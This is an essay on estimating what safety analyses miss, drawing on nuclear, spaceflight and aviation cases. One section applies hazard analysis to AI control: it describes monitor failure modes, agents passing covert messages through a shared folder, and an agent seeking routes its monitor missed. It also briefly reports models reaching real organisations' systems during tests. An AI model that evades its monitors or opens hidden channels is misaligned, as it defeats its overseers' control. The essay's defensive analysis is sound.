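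Biologists use the same kind of overlap to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of a second catch have marks. Here the second team found 20 of the first team's 40 hazards, or half. If it finds half of all hazards, its own 30 are half of the total. So there are 60 hazards, and both teams missed 10:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60,$$

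where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number in common. Even when the method's assumptions hold, chance alone could put the estimate roughly ten too high or too low.

The main assumption is that the second team is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not the first team found it. This is rarely true, because some hazards are obvious to everybody. Suppose the robot really has 90 hazards, and 15 are so obvious that both teams always find them. Of the other 75, the first team finds a third (25) and the second finds a fifth (15). If they search independently, about 5 of these will be the same. The first team then has 15 + 25 = 40 hazards, the second has 15 + 15 = 30, and they share 15 + 5 = 20.

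These are the numbers we started with, so the formula still gives 60, which implies that the teams missed 10 hazards. They actually missed 40. The obvious hazards enlarge the overlap and make both teams look more thorough than they are.

The general form makes the direction of the error clear. Let $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ be the average chances that each team finds a hazard, and let $c$ be the covariance between the two teams' chances across all $N$ hazards. It is positive when the hazards that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the other. The estimate then comes out at about

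$$N \times \frac{\bar{a}\,\bar{b}}{\bar{a}\,\bar{b} + c}.$$

The estimate is right on average if $c$ is zero and too low if $c$ is positive. In the example, $\bar{a}\,\bar{b}$ is about 0.148 and $c$ is about 0.074, so the estimate is two thirds of the true value of 90.

Hazards that neither team could ever think of make the problem worse. Adding 30 of these would bring the total to 120 without changing either team's list. If both teams are engineers with the same training and the same drawings, the stretch by the loading bay that is wet every morning could easily be one of these hazards.

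Suppose instead that the second team consists of the cleaner, the porter and two nurses. They also list 30 hazards, but only 10 are on the engineers' list. The estimate for the same corridor rises to 40 × 30 / 10 = 120. A team that shares fewer blind spots with the engineers finds more of the hazards they missed and produces a higher estimate of how many remain.

In the car study, the estimated number of missing hazards depends heavily on a few judgements about whether two phrases describe the same hazard. With 21 and 22 hazards and 13 in common, the estimated total is 21 × 22 / 13, or about 36, which is five or six more than the 30 that the analysts found. If they had matched two more pairs, they would have counted 28 hazards out of an estimated 31, leaving about three missing. With two fewer matches, they would have counted 32 out of an estimated 42, leaving ten missing.

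It is also unclear in that case whether the estimate is too high or too low. FMEA and STPA draw attention to different things, which could make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. But both analyses used the same description of the car's sensors and controllers, which has the opposite effect. The causes Sulaman and colleagues summarise are mostly software faults, failed components and communication errors. A wet road is a different kind of cause, and it can make a car stop too late even when its parts are working.

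The estimate is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. A small overlap is good evidence that many hazards are still missing, especially if both teams used the same method, but a large overlap may mean either that the lists are nearly complete or that the teams think alike.

### STPA on AI systems

Researchers have also tried STPA on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) examines how developers currently search for hazards and build safety cases, and argues that a more systematic approach would give more assurance. It then analyses one threat model based on AI control, an approach in which developers assume that a model may be working against them and use monitoring and restrictions to limit the damage.

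The analysis found causal factors that could lead to losses. The researchers also expect STPA to help with communication and with preparing for incidents. They discuss its limitations and its cost to developers, and recommend further work before anyone decides whether developers should adopt it. That caution is sensible, because the list shows that STPA can find causal factors in AI systems, but not how many it misses. Checking that would require a second analysis of the same threat model, or incidents to compare with the list.

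A simple case shows what engineers could expect. Imagine an AI agent that writes and runs code, a monitoring program that can block its actions, and a person who reviews whatever the monitor flags. "Block" can go wrong in the same four ways as "brake":

- The monitor doesn't block a harmful action.
- It blocks the agent halfway through moving a database and leaves the records split between two places.
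- It blocks an action that has already run.
- It blocks the action once but lets an identical second attempt through.

The developers might well have overlooked the half-moved database if they had asked only how the agent could cause harm. Treating the reviewer as a controller with a process model is also useful. The reviewer may believe that the monitor examines every action when it examines only a sample, and so approve actions that nobody has checked.

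The difficulty is again that the control structure can be incomplete. If two copies of the agent can write to the same folder, they can pass each other messages, but a diagram with arrows only between each agent, its monitor and the reviewer omits that channel. For security, Leveson and Thomas have engineers ask how an adversary could fake, block or tamper with each command and each piece of feedback. This fits AI control well, with the agent as the possible adversary, but it covers only the arrows in the diagram.

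A missing arrow is also a more serious problem here than in the hospital. The hospital floor gets wet whatever the engineers put in their diagram, and an omission may happen to do no harm. But an agent trying to get round its monitor would search for routes the developers had overlooked. Comparing the diagram with logs of the files and network addresses that agents used would reveal some of these routes, though only after an agent had used them, and only if the logs covered that folder.

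## Predicted reactor and spacecraft risk against the operating record

A list made in advance is better tested against the record of what later happened than against another list, and nuclear engineers have done this on a large scale. Since the 1970s they have predicted how often a power reactor's core will melt, and several cores have melted in that time.

The method is probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, sums it up as three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Analysts start from an event such as a pump stopping, and follow what could happen next as each safety system works or fails. Each path is an accident sequence. For every sequence that ends in a damaged core, they multiply how often it starts by the probability of each later failure, and then they add up the results:

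$$\text{CDF} = \sum_i f_i \, p_{i1} \, p_{i2} \cdots$$

Core damage frequency (CDF) is the expected number of damaged cores per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Here $f_i$ is how often sequence $i$ starts, and each $p$ is the probability of the next failure given the ones before it.

A sequence that nobody listed adds nothing to this sum, as if it were impossible. If the delivery robot's engineers listed only wet floors and worn brakes, the risk from long parcels would count as zero even if the robot carried one every afternoon. Analysts can add a margin for unlisted causes, but they can't work out its size from the sum.

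### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power, had already tried to estimate the chance of a major accident. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two estimates from the mid-1960s. One was no more than one accident in 500 years of operation, and the other was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, doubted that such techniques could give assurance "that all failure modes are indeed considered".

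The AEC nevertheless hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a much larger study with nearly 60 experts. The newly created Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it in 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, usually known as WASH-1400. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, uncertain by a factor of five either way.

Critics attacked these figures, and the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues praised the method in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (September 1978) and said the NRC should use it more. They couldn't tell whether the core melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty.

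Some of the worst errors were in the estimates for accidents the study had listed. Rasmussen's team needed the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, all three fail together once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred also involves the neighbouring rods, all three fail together once in a million attempts. The team took the geometric mean of the two, one in a billion. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The ordinary average would be about one in two million, which is 500 times higher.

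They wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when building such trees. They didn't prove this, but their reason seems to be that a real reactor has perhaps billions of possible paths, so analysts have to pick out a manageable number. They said it was important to show with reasonable assurance that only small contributions are missing. They called a contribution significant if it would at least double the overall risk.

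Two questions about WASH-1400 remained. The first was whether Rasmussen's team had stopped calculating too soon and dropped sequences that mattered. The team had roughly added up the improbable sequences it dropped and reported a small total, which the reviewers saw no reason to doubt. They hadn't checked it, but someone could, because the team had identified those sequences. The second was whether the team had known enough engineering to think of every significant sequence, and no similar sum can answer that.

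The reviewers disagreed about how much risk unidentified accident sequences might add. In the three years since publication, nobody had found a new sequence that doubled the risk. Some members concluded that unidentified sequences might add anything from a small amount to a small multiple of the estimate, but not ten times the estimate or more. Some had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the group, questioned whether anyone could be so confident about a system as complex as a nuclear plant. He doubted that the method could show that the combined risk from known and unknown sequences was well below the limit set by experience.

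That limit was weak, because power reactors had run for only several hundred relevant reactor-years without a core melt. The reviewers noted that the lowest core-melt rate this record could rule out was less than a hundred times WASH-1400's estimate.

The reviewers' own test would take a very long time to settle from operating experience. Suppose the listed sequences cause an average of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years and the unlisted ones cause another. To distinguish one melt from two in that period, with a 5% chance of error either way, we would need enough reactor-years to expect about 16 core melts from the listed sequences alone. That takes 320,000 reactor-years, or 800 years with 400 reactors. A significant omission could go undetected in the accident statistics for centuries, although a single accident might reveal it much sooner.

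### Was Three Mile Island on the list?

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of WASH-1400's executive summary. Two months later, on 28 March, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the pumps that fed water to its steam generators. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened but then failed to close. An indicator in the control room made it appear that the valve had closed. The operators cut back the emergency cooling because the water level they could see looked too high. They took more than two hours to find the open valve, and part of the core melted.

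There is a strong case that WASH-1400 had covered the accident, which was a small leak that followed a routine disturbance and was made worse by human error. Six months earlier, Lewis's group had noted that WASH-1400 found all three to be important contributors to risk, and had complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't reflect this. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* also credits WASH-1400 with foreseeing small leaks and operator error. Robert Budnitz, a member of Lewis's group, said in a 2015 lecture, 40 years after WASH-1400, that it had missed no important accident sequence.

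Rasmussen's team studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. The reviewers objected that reactors differ and that the team had not estimated how much uncertainty this added. Westinghouse built the study's one pressurised-water reactor, while Babcock & Wilcox supplied the reactor at Three Mile Island.

Congressman Morris Udall asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which advises the NRC, what WASH-1400's methods would have predicted for two earlier events at Babcock & Wilcox plants. ACRS (1980) replied with an analysis by three of its fellows, who also examined Three Mile Island. They found that in these plants the relief valve opened whenever the main feedwater stopped, even if the backup pumps worked. WASH-1400's event tree for such disturbances omitted this opening, and with it the chance that the valve would then stick open, so applying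 the tree directly gave "meaningless results".

So the fellows drew a new tree for these plants and filled it in, mostly with WASH-1400's own figures:

| Step at Three Mile Island | Frequency or probability |
|---|---|
| The main feedwater stops | 3 per reactor-year |
| Nobody has blocked the relief valve shut beforehand | 0.5 |
| The valve opens and sticks | 0.03 |
| The operators cut back the emergency cooling | 0.027 |
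| The operators don't close off the stuck valve in time | 0.125 |

The product is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one such accident every 6,600 reactor-years. That is three times WASH-1400's figure for all core melts combined. By the reviewers' test, this sequence was therefore a significant omission for Babcock & Wilcox plants. The fellows added that analysts could have calculated this frequency before the accident, because they had the data and the method and lacked only a tree for this design.

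The two operator figures are the weakest. The fellows followed WASH-1400 in assuming that people in the control room make mistakes independently, so 0.027 is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 and 0.125 is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5. But they noted that the operators at a similar plant had followed a procedure when they cut back the cooling, and the procedure may have been wrong, in which case three people would follow it as readily as one. Putting 0.3 and 0.5 in the table instead gives nearly 7 × 10⁻³, or one accident in about 150 reactor-years. The French utility Électricité de France had found a similar sensitivity. It calculated 3 × 10⁻⁷ for Three Mile Island using WASH-1400's method, but up to 6 × 10⁻³, or 20,000 times higher, when it linked the events through operator errors.

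Whether the accident was on the list therefore depends on how finely we describe it. The list included "a small leak, made worse by operators" but not "the valve opens after every loss of feedwater, sticks, and the operators cut back the cooling because the water level looks too high". ACRS similarly told Udall that the probability of a past sequence is "ill-defined" because it depends on which other sequences it is grouped with. Budnitz's claim is fair at the coarser level, but an operator needs the finer description, because nobody could learn from "a small leak" to distrust the water level.

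There had also been a warning before Three Mile Island. On 24 September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor lost its main feedwater, its relief valve stuck open, and the operators turned off the emergency cooling after about three minutes. They found the valve and closed it off after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power and its fuel was nearly new, so it produced much less heat after shutdown than the one at Three Mile Island. Almost a year later, Lewis's group wrote that early signs of accidents missing from WASH-1400 might be expected by then. Davis-Besse was one, but the group wrote that any such signs had "so far escaped recognition", with the possible exception of a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

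### Counting core melts

*Beware of the Assumptions* (Apostolakis, 2014), written when Apostolakis was an NRC commissioner, distinguishes two ways to estimate core damage frequency. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) starts from "identified accident scenarios" and data on components. A global statistical analysis divides the number of damaged cores by the years of reactor operation. This method doesn't require a list of scenarios, so it can include accidents that nobody foresaw, but someone has to decide which accidents and plants to count.

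After the Fukushima accident of 2011, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry counted four melted cores, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in about 14,500 reactor-years worldwide. That is one in 3,625, which they rounded to one in 5,000. They left out Three Mile Island because they were interested in major releases of radioactivity. Other choices that somebody could defend give quite different rates:

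| What to count, up to 2011 | Core melts | Reactor-years (approx.) | One core melt per |
|---|---|---|---|
| US plants only | 1 | 3,600 | 3,600 reactor-years |
| All plants, one accident per site | 3 | 14,500 | 4,800 reactor-years |
| All plants, each melted core | 5 | 14,500 | 2,900 reactor-years |
| The same, plus three earlier partial melts | 8 | 14,500 | 1,800 reactor-years |

The partial melts happened at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. The rate in every row is higher than WASH-1400's estimate of one in 20,000, though the rate in the second row is about four times as high, which is within the report's uncertainty factor of five.

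The choice of row also changes how surprising the record is. If WASH-1400's figure had been right for every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more accidents by 2011 would have been about 4%. Treating the five melted cores as independent lowers the chance to less than 0.1%. That is too harsh on the estimate, because one tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. But counting the site once leaves out the risk that comes from having several reactors side by side.

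Critics of pooling say the average describes no actual plant. Chernobyl's reactor had an unstable design that no American plant shares and lacked a Western-style containment building, and WASH-1400 did not assess it. Plants have also changed since Three Mile Island, so a rate that includes data from the 1970s may be too high for today's plants.

Both points are reasonable but easy to misuse. Anyone who leaves out Chernobyl should also leave out the accident-free years of the other reactors of that type. If analysts remove each plant that has an accident on the grounds that it was unusual, the remaining plants will always look safe. The fair way is to choose which reactors to count by criteria that analysts would have accepted before the accidents.

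A narrow pool, by contrast, contains too little data to test the predictions. One accident in 3,600 American reactor-years is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere between one in 650 reactor-years and one in 142,000. The United States has accumulated more than 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt, but even that can't exclude a rate of one in 1,500. The predictions for American plants may be right, but the American record is too short to confirm them.

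WASH-1400 had partly anticipated Fukushima, as it had Three Mile Island. The earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami then flooded the emergency generators, leaving the reactors without the electricity they needed for cooling. Bartel notes that WASH-1400 had identified this kind of power loss, known as station blackout, as important. But it studied plants in Virginia and Pennsylvania, so a tsunami on the coast of Japan was outside its scope. It also concluded that earthquakes added negligibly to the risk, a conclusion that did not convince Lewis's group.

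### Estimates of Space Shuttle risk

NASA began using fault trees in the 1960s, but Bartel reports that the results were so uncertain that the agency started to back away from the method around the time the nuclear industry adopted it. The Space Shuttle first flew in 1981, and Challenger broke up on the program's 25th flight, in January 1986. Afterward, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA to estimate the probability of losing a Shuttle. In his appendix to the presidential commission's report, he wrote that the answers ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

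In 2011, as the Shuttle programme was ending, NASA analysts worked backwards from their risk model of the current Shuttle, through its modifications, to estimate the risk of earlier flights. They put the risk at about 1 in 10 per flight for the early missions, up to and including Challenger, and about 1 in 90 at the end of the programme. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68.

The record rules out the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, at which the chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights is about one in a million. The single loss in the first 25 flights doesn't help choose between the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and NASA's later estimate of 1 in 10, because the chance of exactly one loss is about 20% under either. The expected number of losses in those flights was 0.25 at the engineers' estimate and 2.5 at NASA's.

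The evidence for the higher figure is the detailed model, which is itself a list of ways the shuttle could fail. The analysts who made it knew that leaking booster seals had destroyed Challenger and that foam from the fuel tank had fatally damaged Columbia in 2003, so they could include both. Engineers had seen both problems on flights before those accidents, so the managers' figure was low mainly because they misjudged known problems. The revised estimate therefore shows how badly NASA's managers underestimated the risk in the early 1980s, but it doesn't measure how much the analysts of 2011 were still leaving out.

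### How much of the gap is omission

Write $T$ for the true rate of core melts, $t_i$ for the true rate of each listed sequence, $p_i$ for its predicted rate, and $u$ for the combined rate of everything unlisted. Then the difference between the truth and the prediction is

$$T - \sum_i p_i = \sum_i (t_i - p_i) + u.$$

The operating record lets us estimate only $T$, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap comes from wrong probabilities and how much from omitted sequences.

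It does limit $u$, which can't be larger than $T$ because none of these rates can be negative. With three accidents in 14,500 reactor-years, the 95% upper limit on $T$ is about one in 1,650. On average across the world's plants up to 2011, unlisted sequences therefore caused no more than about one core melt in 1,650 reactor-years. This limit is loose, at twelve times WASH-1400's total estimate, but it rules out frequent unlisted accidents.

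The lower limit is zero, because wrong probabilities could explain the whole gap. In newer failure data, the NRC staff found that turbine-driven pumps failed at 10 to 100 times the rate used in WASH-1400. According to the ACRS letter, the staff's preliminary view was that the new data might raise the core melt estimate about threefold. That alone would bring the estimate from one in 20,000 to about one in 6,700. The difference between this and the observed one in 4,800 could easily be chance. Yet the fellows' tree shows that at least one important sequence was missing.

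A prediction can match the record even when several important accident sequences are missing from the list, because errors can cancel. Lewis's group found that WASH-1400 gave no credit for people's ability to improvise during an accident, as the operators did during the Browns Ferry fire. This omission raised the risk estimate, while missing sequences lowered it.

Poor operation is even harder to classify. The relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open after cycling about nine times, because somebody had left a relay out of its control circuit. At Three Mile Island the backup pumps didn't deliver water at first, which Bartel attributes to an unauthorised maintenance procedure. An analyst could call each of these an unlisted cause or a listed failure with too low a probability. A missing relay, for example, could be counted under "valve fails to close". The choice determines which term of the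 equation accounts for that part of the gap.

Near misses are more informative than a count of core melts because each one comes with a cause. By the NRC staff's figures, a loss of feedwater followed by a stuck relief valve should have happened about once every 33 reactor-years at a Babcock & Wilcox plant, often enough for engineers to see the pattern before a core melted. The NRC now has a programme that works out how close such events came to damaging a core, partly to find problems that risk assessments have missed. But somebody still has to notice that an event at one plant is missing from the analysis of another. The operators at Davis-Besse closed off their stuck valve in time. Eighteen months later, the operators at Three Mile Island faced another stuck valve and the same misleading water level, and the fellows drew their tree for these plants only after that.

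## Accident investigations and who could have known the missing assumption

The operators at Davis-Besse had learned about a problem that was still missing from the risk analysis of similar plants. Accident investigators often find out who knew what by questioning the people involved and reading what they wrote before the accident.

The cases they describe fall roughly into three classes:

- *Listed.* The safety analysis stated the assumption, but it was false or nobody had checked it properly.
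- *Known but unlisted.* The analysis left the assumption out, although somebody knew about the problem, as the cleaner knows about the wet floor by the loading bay.
- *Unknown.* Nobody could reasonably have known about the problem at the time, just as nobody could have listed X-rays before Röntgen discovered them.

Only accidents in which nobody knew the missing assumption support the strong claim that no team, however careful, could have listed every assumption. In the other accidents, people checked too little or asked too few colleagues.

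The classes overlap, because a false assumption on the list often depends on another that was left out. The robot's register includes the assumption that braking slows the robot by 2 m/s every second. This is false on a wet floor, but we could equally say that the register left out "the floor is dry". To classify an accident, I ask which assumption somebody would have had to check to prevent it, and whether that assumption was listed, known to somebody but unlisted, or known to nobody.

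### Listed assumptions that nobody checked properly

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they push the nose up. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail. It acted when one sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, so a false reading from that sensor was enough to set it off.

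The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's safety analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had listed the hazard that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. It rated this hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and its assessment relied on four assumptions about pilots:

- Pilots readily recognise the problem and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
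- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the rules and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

Boeing also put pilots in a simulator and moved the simulated tail as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column get heavier. But Boeing didn't simulate the faulty sensor that could cause all this, so the pilots weren't distracted by the other warnings that a false reading sets off on a real flight. The stick shaker rattles the control column, and alerts show that the captain's and first officer's instruments disagree about speed and altitude.

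On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20° higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few pushes, which they countered only in part. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the sensors on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by 59°, and the crash killed 157 people.

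On the flight before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew encountered the same fault in the same aircraft. They switched off the electric trim, turned it back on, and when the problem returned, switched it off again for the rest of the flight. They landed safely, but the NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA described the fault in the flight manual and told pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off, but this didn't make the assumption about their response true. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and, judging by the flight data, used them. The aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling back on the column. The data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS acted once more.

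This is a case of a listed assumption, because Boeing had written down what it expected of pilots. Running the simulator test with a faulty sensor would probably have shown that Boeing expected too much. The test also relied on an unlisted assumption, that the pilots would have nothing else to deal with. Boeing had good reason to question that assumption. US rules already required that crews be able to understand alerts even when several occurred together, and in a 2002 study, the FAA and industry had called for better ways to check how people respond to failures.

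I expected the loss of the British patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230 to be a case of a hazard missing from the list. On 2 September 2006, over Afghanistan, leaking fuel touched an exposed hot pipe and caught fire, killing all 14 people on board (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). Haddon-Cave had led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), where he wrote that the aircraft's safety case took nearly four years, cost over £400,000 and "missed the key dangers" (quoted in London Review of Books, *Normalisation of Deviance*).

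Yet the fire hazard was on the list, as number H73, so an inspector who checked only for its presence would have found it. According to the extract published as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the contractor BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 had both labels. The Nimrod project team later rated it "Tolerable".

Haddon-Cave also found that many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That belief worked like the catch-all assumption "nothing else interferes", because it gave people a reason to accept every open item at once without investigating any of them.

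In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a similar failure in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Its models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The test instructions listed the assumption that the models had no internet access, but that assumption was false, and neither Anthropic nor the company running the test environment knew. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem.

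### Aloha flight 243 and the joint that inspectors could skip

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands with 95 people on board when about 18 feet of the cabin's skin and structure tore away. The decompression swept a flight attendant out of the aircraft, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1989), but the pilots were able to land.

In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) explains why engineers had not expected this. They believed that fatigue cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them. If the skin did tear, they expected metal strips called tear straps to redirect the tear, opening a small flap that would release the pressure. The design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches (about a metre).

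Boeing had tested both beliefs. It drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the holes stayed under 40 inches. It also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice its design life, without producing a major crack.

Unlike the test section, the aircraft that failed was 19 years old, flew in warm, salty air, and had poor bonding between the overlapping sheets of its skin. Salt water got between the sheets, corroded them and forced them apart, which put more stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed at many neighbouring rivet holes and then suddenly joined into one crack too long for the tear straps to stop. Engineers call this multi-site damage, and *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes* notes that it was "not originally taken into account".

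Downer presents the Aloha flight 243 accident as one nobody could have foreseen. But the NTSB (1989) believed that Aloha had enough information about the overlapping joints to have found and repaired the damage. The history in the FAA's *Boeing 737-200* supports the NTSB's view. By 1987, people had found cracks in several of these joints on aircraft in service, including joint S-10 on the right side. That year, Boeing upgraded its inspection bulletin, which covered S-10 on both sides, to an alert. The FAA then made inspections compulsory, but only for joint S-4, and the joint that failed on flight 243 was S-10 on the left side.

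Downer has a partial defence. Engineers knew that the joints cracked, but they widely believed that no such crack could grow from undetectable to 40 inches between inspections, so the cracks seemed less urgent than they were. He also points out that US accident reports conventionally assign blame, which may make investigators too ready to conclude that somebody should have known. Aloha protested that it had complied with every FAA order, and it faced few or no sanctions.

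Still, someone could have prevented the accident by inspecting S-10 closely and repairing it, without understanding how cracks join up. Boeing had put that joint on its own list, but the FAA left it off the compulsory one. I would therefore class Aloha as known but unlisted, although an inspection might have missed the cracks.

### Ice in the fuel of a Boeing 777

The accident to a British Airways Boeing 777 at Heathrow on 17 January 2008 is a better candidate for a case of an unknown assumption. The aircraft was approaching from Beijing and was 720 feet above the ground when the autothrottle commanded more power. The right engine lost power instead, and the left engine did the same seven seconds later. The aircraft came down about 330 m short of the paved runway.

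Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) gives the probable cause in *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 1/2010* (2010). Jet fuel naturally contains a little water. During the long flight, with fuel flowing slowly, some of this water froze and stuck to the inside of the fuel system. The ice later came loose and blocked the fuel at the heat exchanger, which warms the fuel with hot engine oil. The AAIB was sure this happened on the right engine and thought it very likely on the left.

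The heat exchanger complied with the certification requirements, which didn't cover a sudden release of ice because, the AAIB writes, "the risk was unrecognised at that time". In *Interim Report 2*, the AAIB adds that, as far as it knew, nobody had ever carried out or proposed the tests it used to reproduce the blockage. The tests also showed that the blockage required particular conditions, since ice couldn't restrict the flow if the fuel in the main tank was warmer than −15 °C at a flow of about 2,700 kg an hour, or warmer than −10 °C at twice that flow.

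Engineers had known for half a century that ice could block an aircraft's fuel supply. In *Icing in Aircraft Fuel Lines*, the FAA engineer Thomas Maloney (2012) describes a B-52 bomber that crashed in 1958 after ice clogged the screen of a fuel pump. Investigators later attributed more than 200 earlier unexplained accidents to ice in the fuel. But engineers apparently didn't know that ice could build up for hours, come loose all at once and block the heat exchanger. Because a heat exchanger warms the fuel, they probably saw it more as a protection against ice than as a place where ice would cause trouble.

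The knowledge from the B-52 was also much less useful than the Boeing bulletin. An airline could learn from the bulletin which joint to inspect, but nobody would have learned from the B-52 to test a heat exchanger with a slug of soft ice. It is fair to class the Heathrow accident as unknown at the level of detail engineers would have needed to prevent it.

The investigators reproduced the ice blockage on a test rig, so other engineers could presumably have done the same earlier if they had thought of it. Once people understood the cause, they could state the missing assumption in a single line. The full *Air Accident Report* (2010) recommends that regulators make sure fuel systems can tolerate a build-up and sudden release of ice. The case supports the claim that a competent team, working with the knowledge of its time, can leave out something important without being careless. It doesn't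 show that there are assumptions nobody could ever state.

### Normal accidents and epistemic accidents

Downer wants to show that accidents like these are bound to happen. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that some systems will have disasters however well people run them. A large plant always has small faults, such as a stuck valve or a tag hanging over a warning light. Each is harmless alone, but occasionally several combine in a way nobody expected. Perrow calls the result a *normal accident*, meaning that it is inevitable, not common. His main example is Three Mile Island.

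Suppose a plant can have 1,000 different minor faults, each present 1% of the time and independent of the others. There are about 166 million ways to choose three of them. If only one in a million of these combinations is dangerous, about 166 are. Each is present a millionth of the time, so the plant spends about an hour and a half a year in a dangerous combination. A team that reviewed one combination a minute would need more than 300 years to review them all.

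The engineers at this plant can already name all 1,000 faults, but the number of combinations makes the problem difficult. An assumption about effects can help here, as the line about slowing by at least 1.43 m/s² did for the robot, because it covers many combinations without naming them.

Downer argues that something can also go wrong with a single, simple part that engineers have tested thoroughly. His argument runs roughly like this:

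1. Engineers can't reproduce the whole world in a test, so they have to choose which conditions to include.
2. They make that choice using their theory of how the part fails.
3. If the theory is wrong, the test may leave out the very condition that would show it.
4. No procedure reliably separates well-supported theories that are true from well-supported theories that are false.
5. Some well-tested systems will therefore fail because of a reasonable belief that was false.

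John Downer calls a failure caused by a reasonable but false assumption an *epistemic accident*. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost part of its fuselage in 1988. Boeing's engineers had believed that the number of pressurisations determined fatigue, so they tested the fuselage by pressurising it repeatedly and left out age, salt water and bad glue. They also thought that a broken engine blade would make the largest hole, so they used blades to test how the fuselage would tear.

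| | Perrow's normal accident | Downer's epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Small, familiar faults combine | A reasonable belief about how something behaves is false |
| Where it is most likely | Complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, with little slack | New designs and new materials |
| Whether the same accident happens again | Very unlikely | Likely, until engineers find the cause |
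| What engineers learn | Little they didn't know | That their theory needs correcting |

Some evidence supports the prediction that such accidents repeat. In 1954 two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months of each other. The first fell into the sea, and investigators couldn't work out until after the second crash that stress had concentrated at the corners of its square windows. Ten months after the Heathrow accident, an engine on another 777 also lost power in flight, although the AAIB's summary doesn't give the cause.

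Downer's conclusion is stronger for systems than for individual accidents. If an aircraft's safety depends on 1,000 beliefs, and engineers are justifiably 99.9% confident in each, the chance that all are true is only about 37%, assuming independent errors. So a long list of well-supported assumptions may well contain a false one. But that doesn't make any particular accident unavoidable. Even if no method is certain to find every error, ordinary inspections can find many, and one might have prevented the Aloha accident.

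Epistemic accidents also fall into more than one of the three classes. The false belief can be a listed assumption, as the 40-inch limit was in Boeing's design, or one that nobody thought to write down. Downer adds that checking a listed assumption can fail because the engineers who design the check may share the mistake they are trying to find.

Downer doesn't apply the label to every accident. *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* attributes the panel blowout on a 737 MAX 9 over Oregon to a simple, preventable manufacturing or maintenance error. He also credits civil aviation's good record largely to cautious design and decades of learning from crashes. If he is right, people filled in much of aviation's register of assumptions after accidents, and developers of a new technology can't gain that experience just by being careful.

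### Warnings, and how they look afterwards

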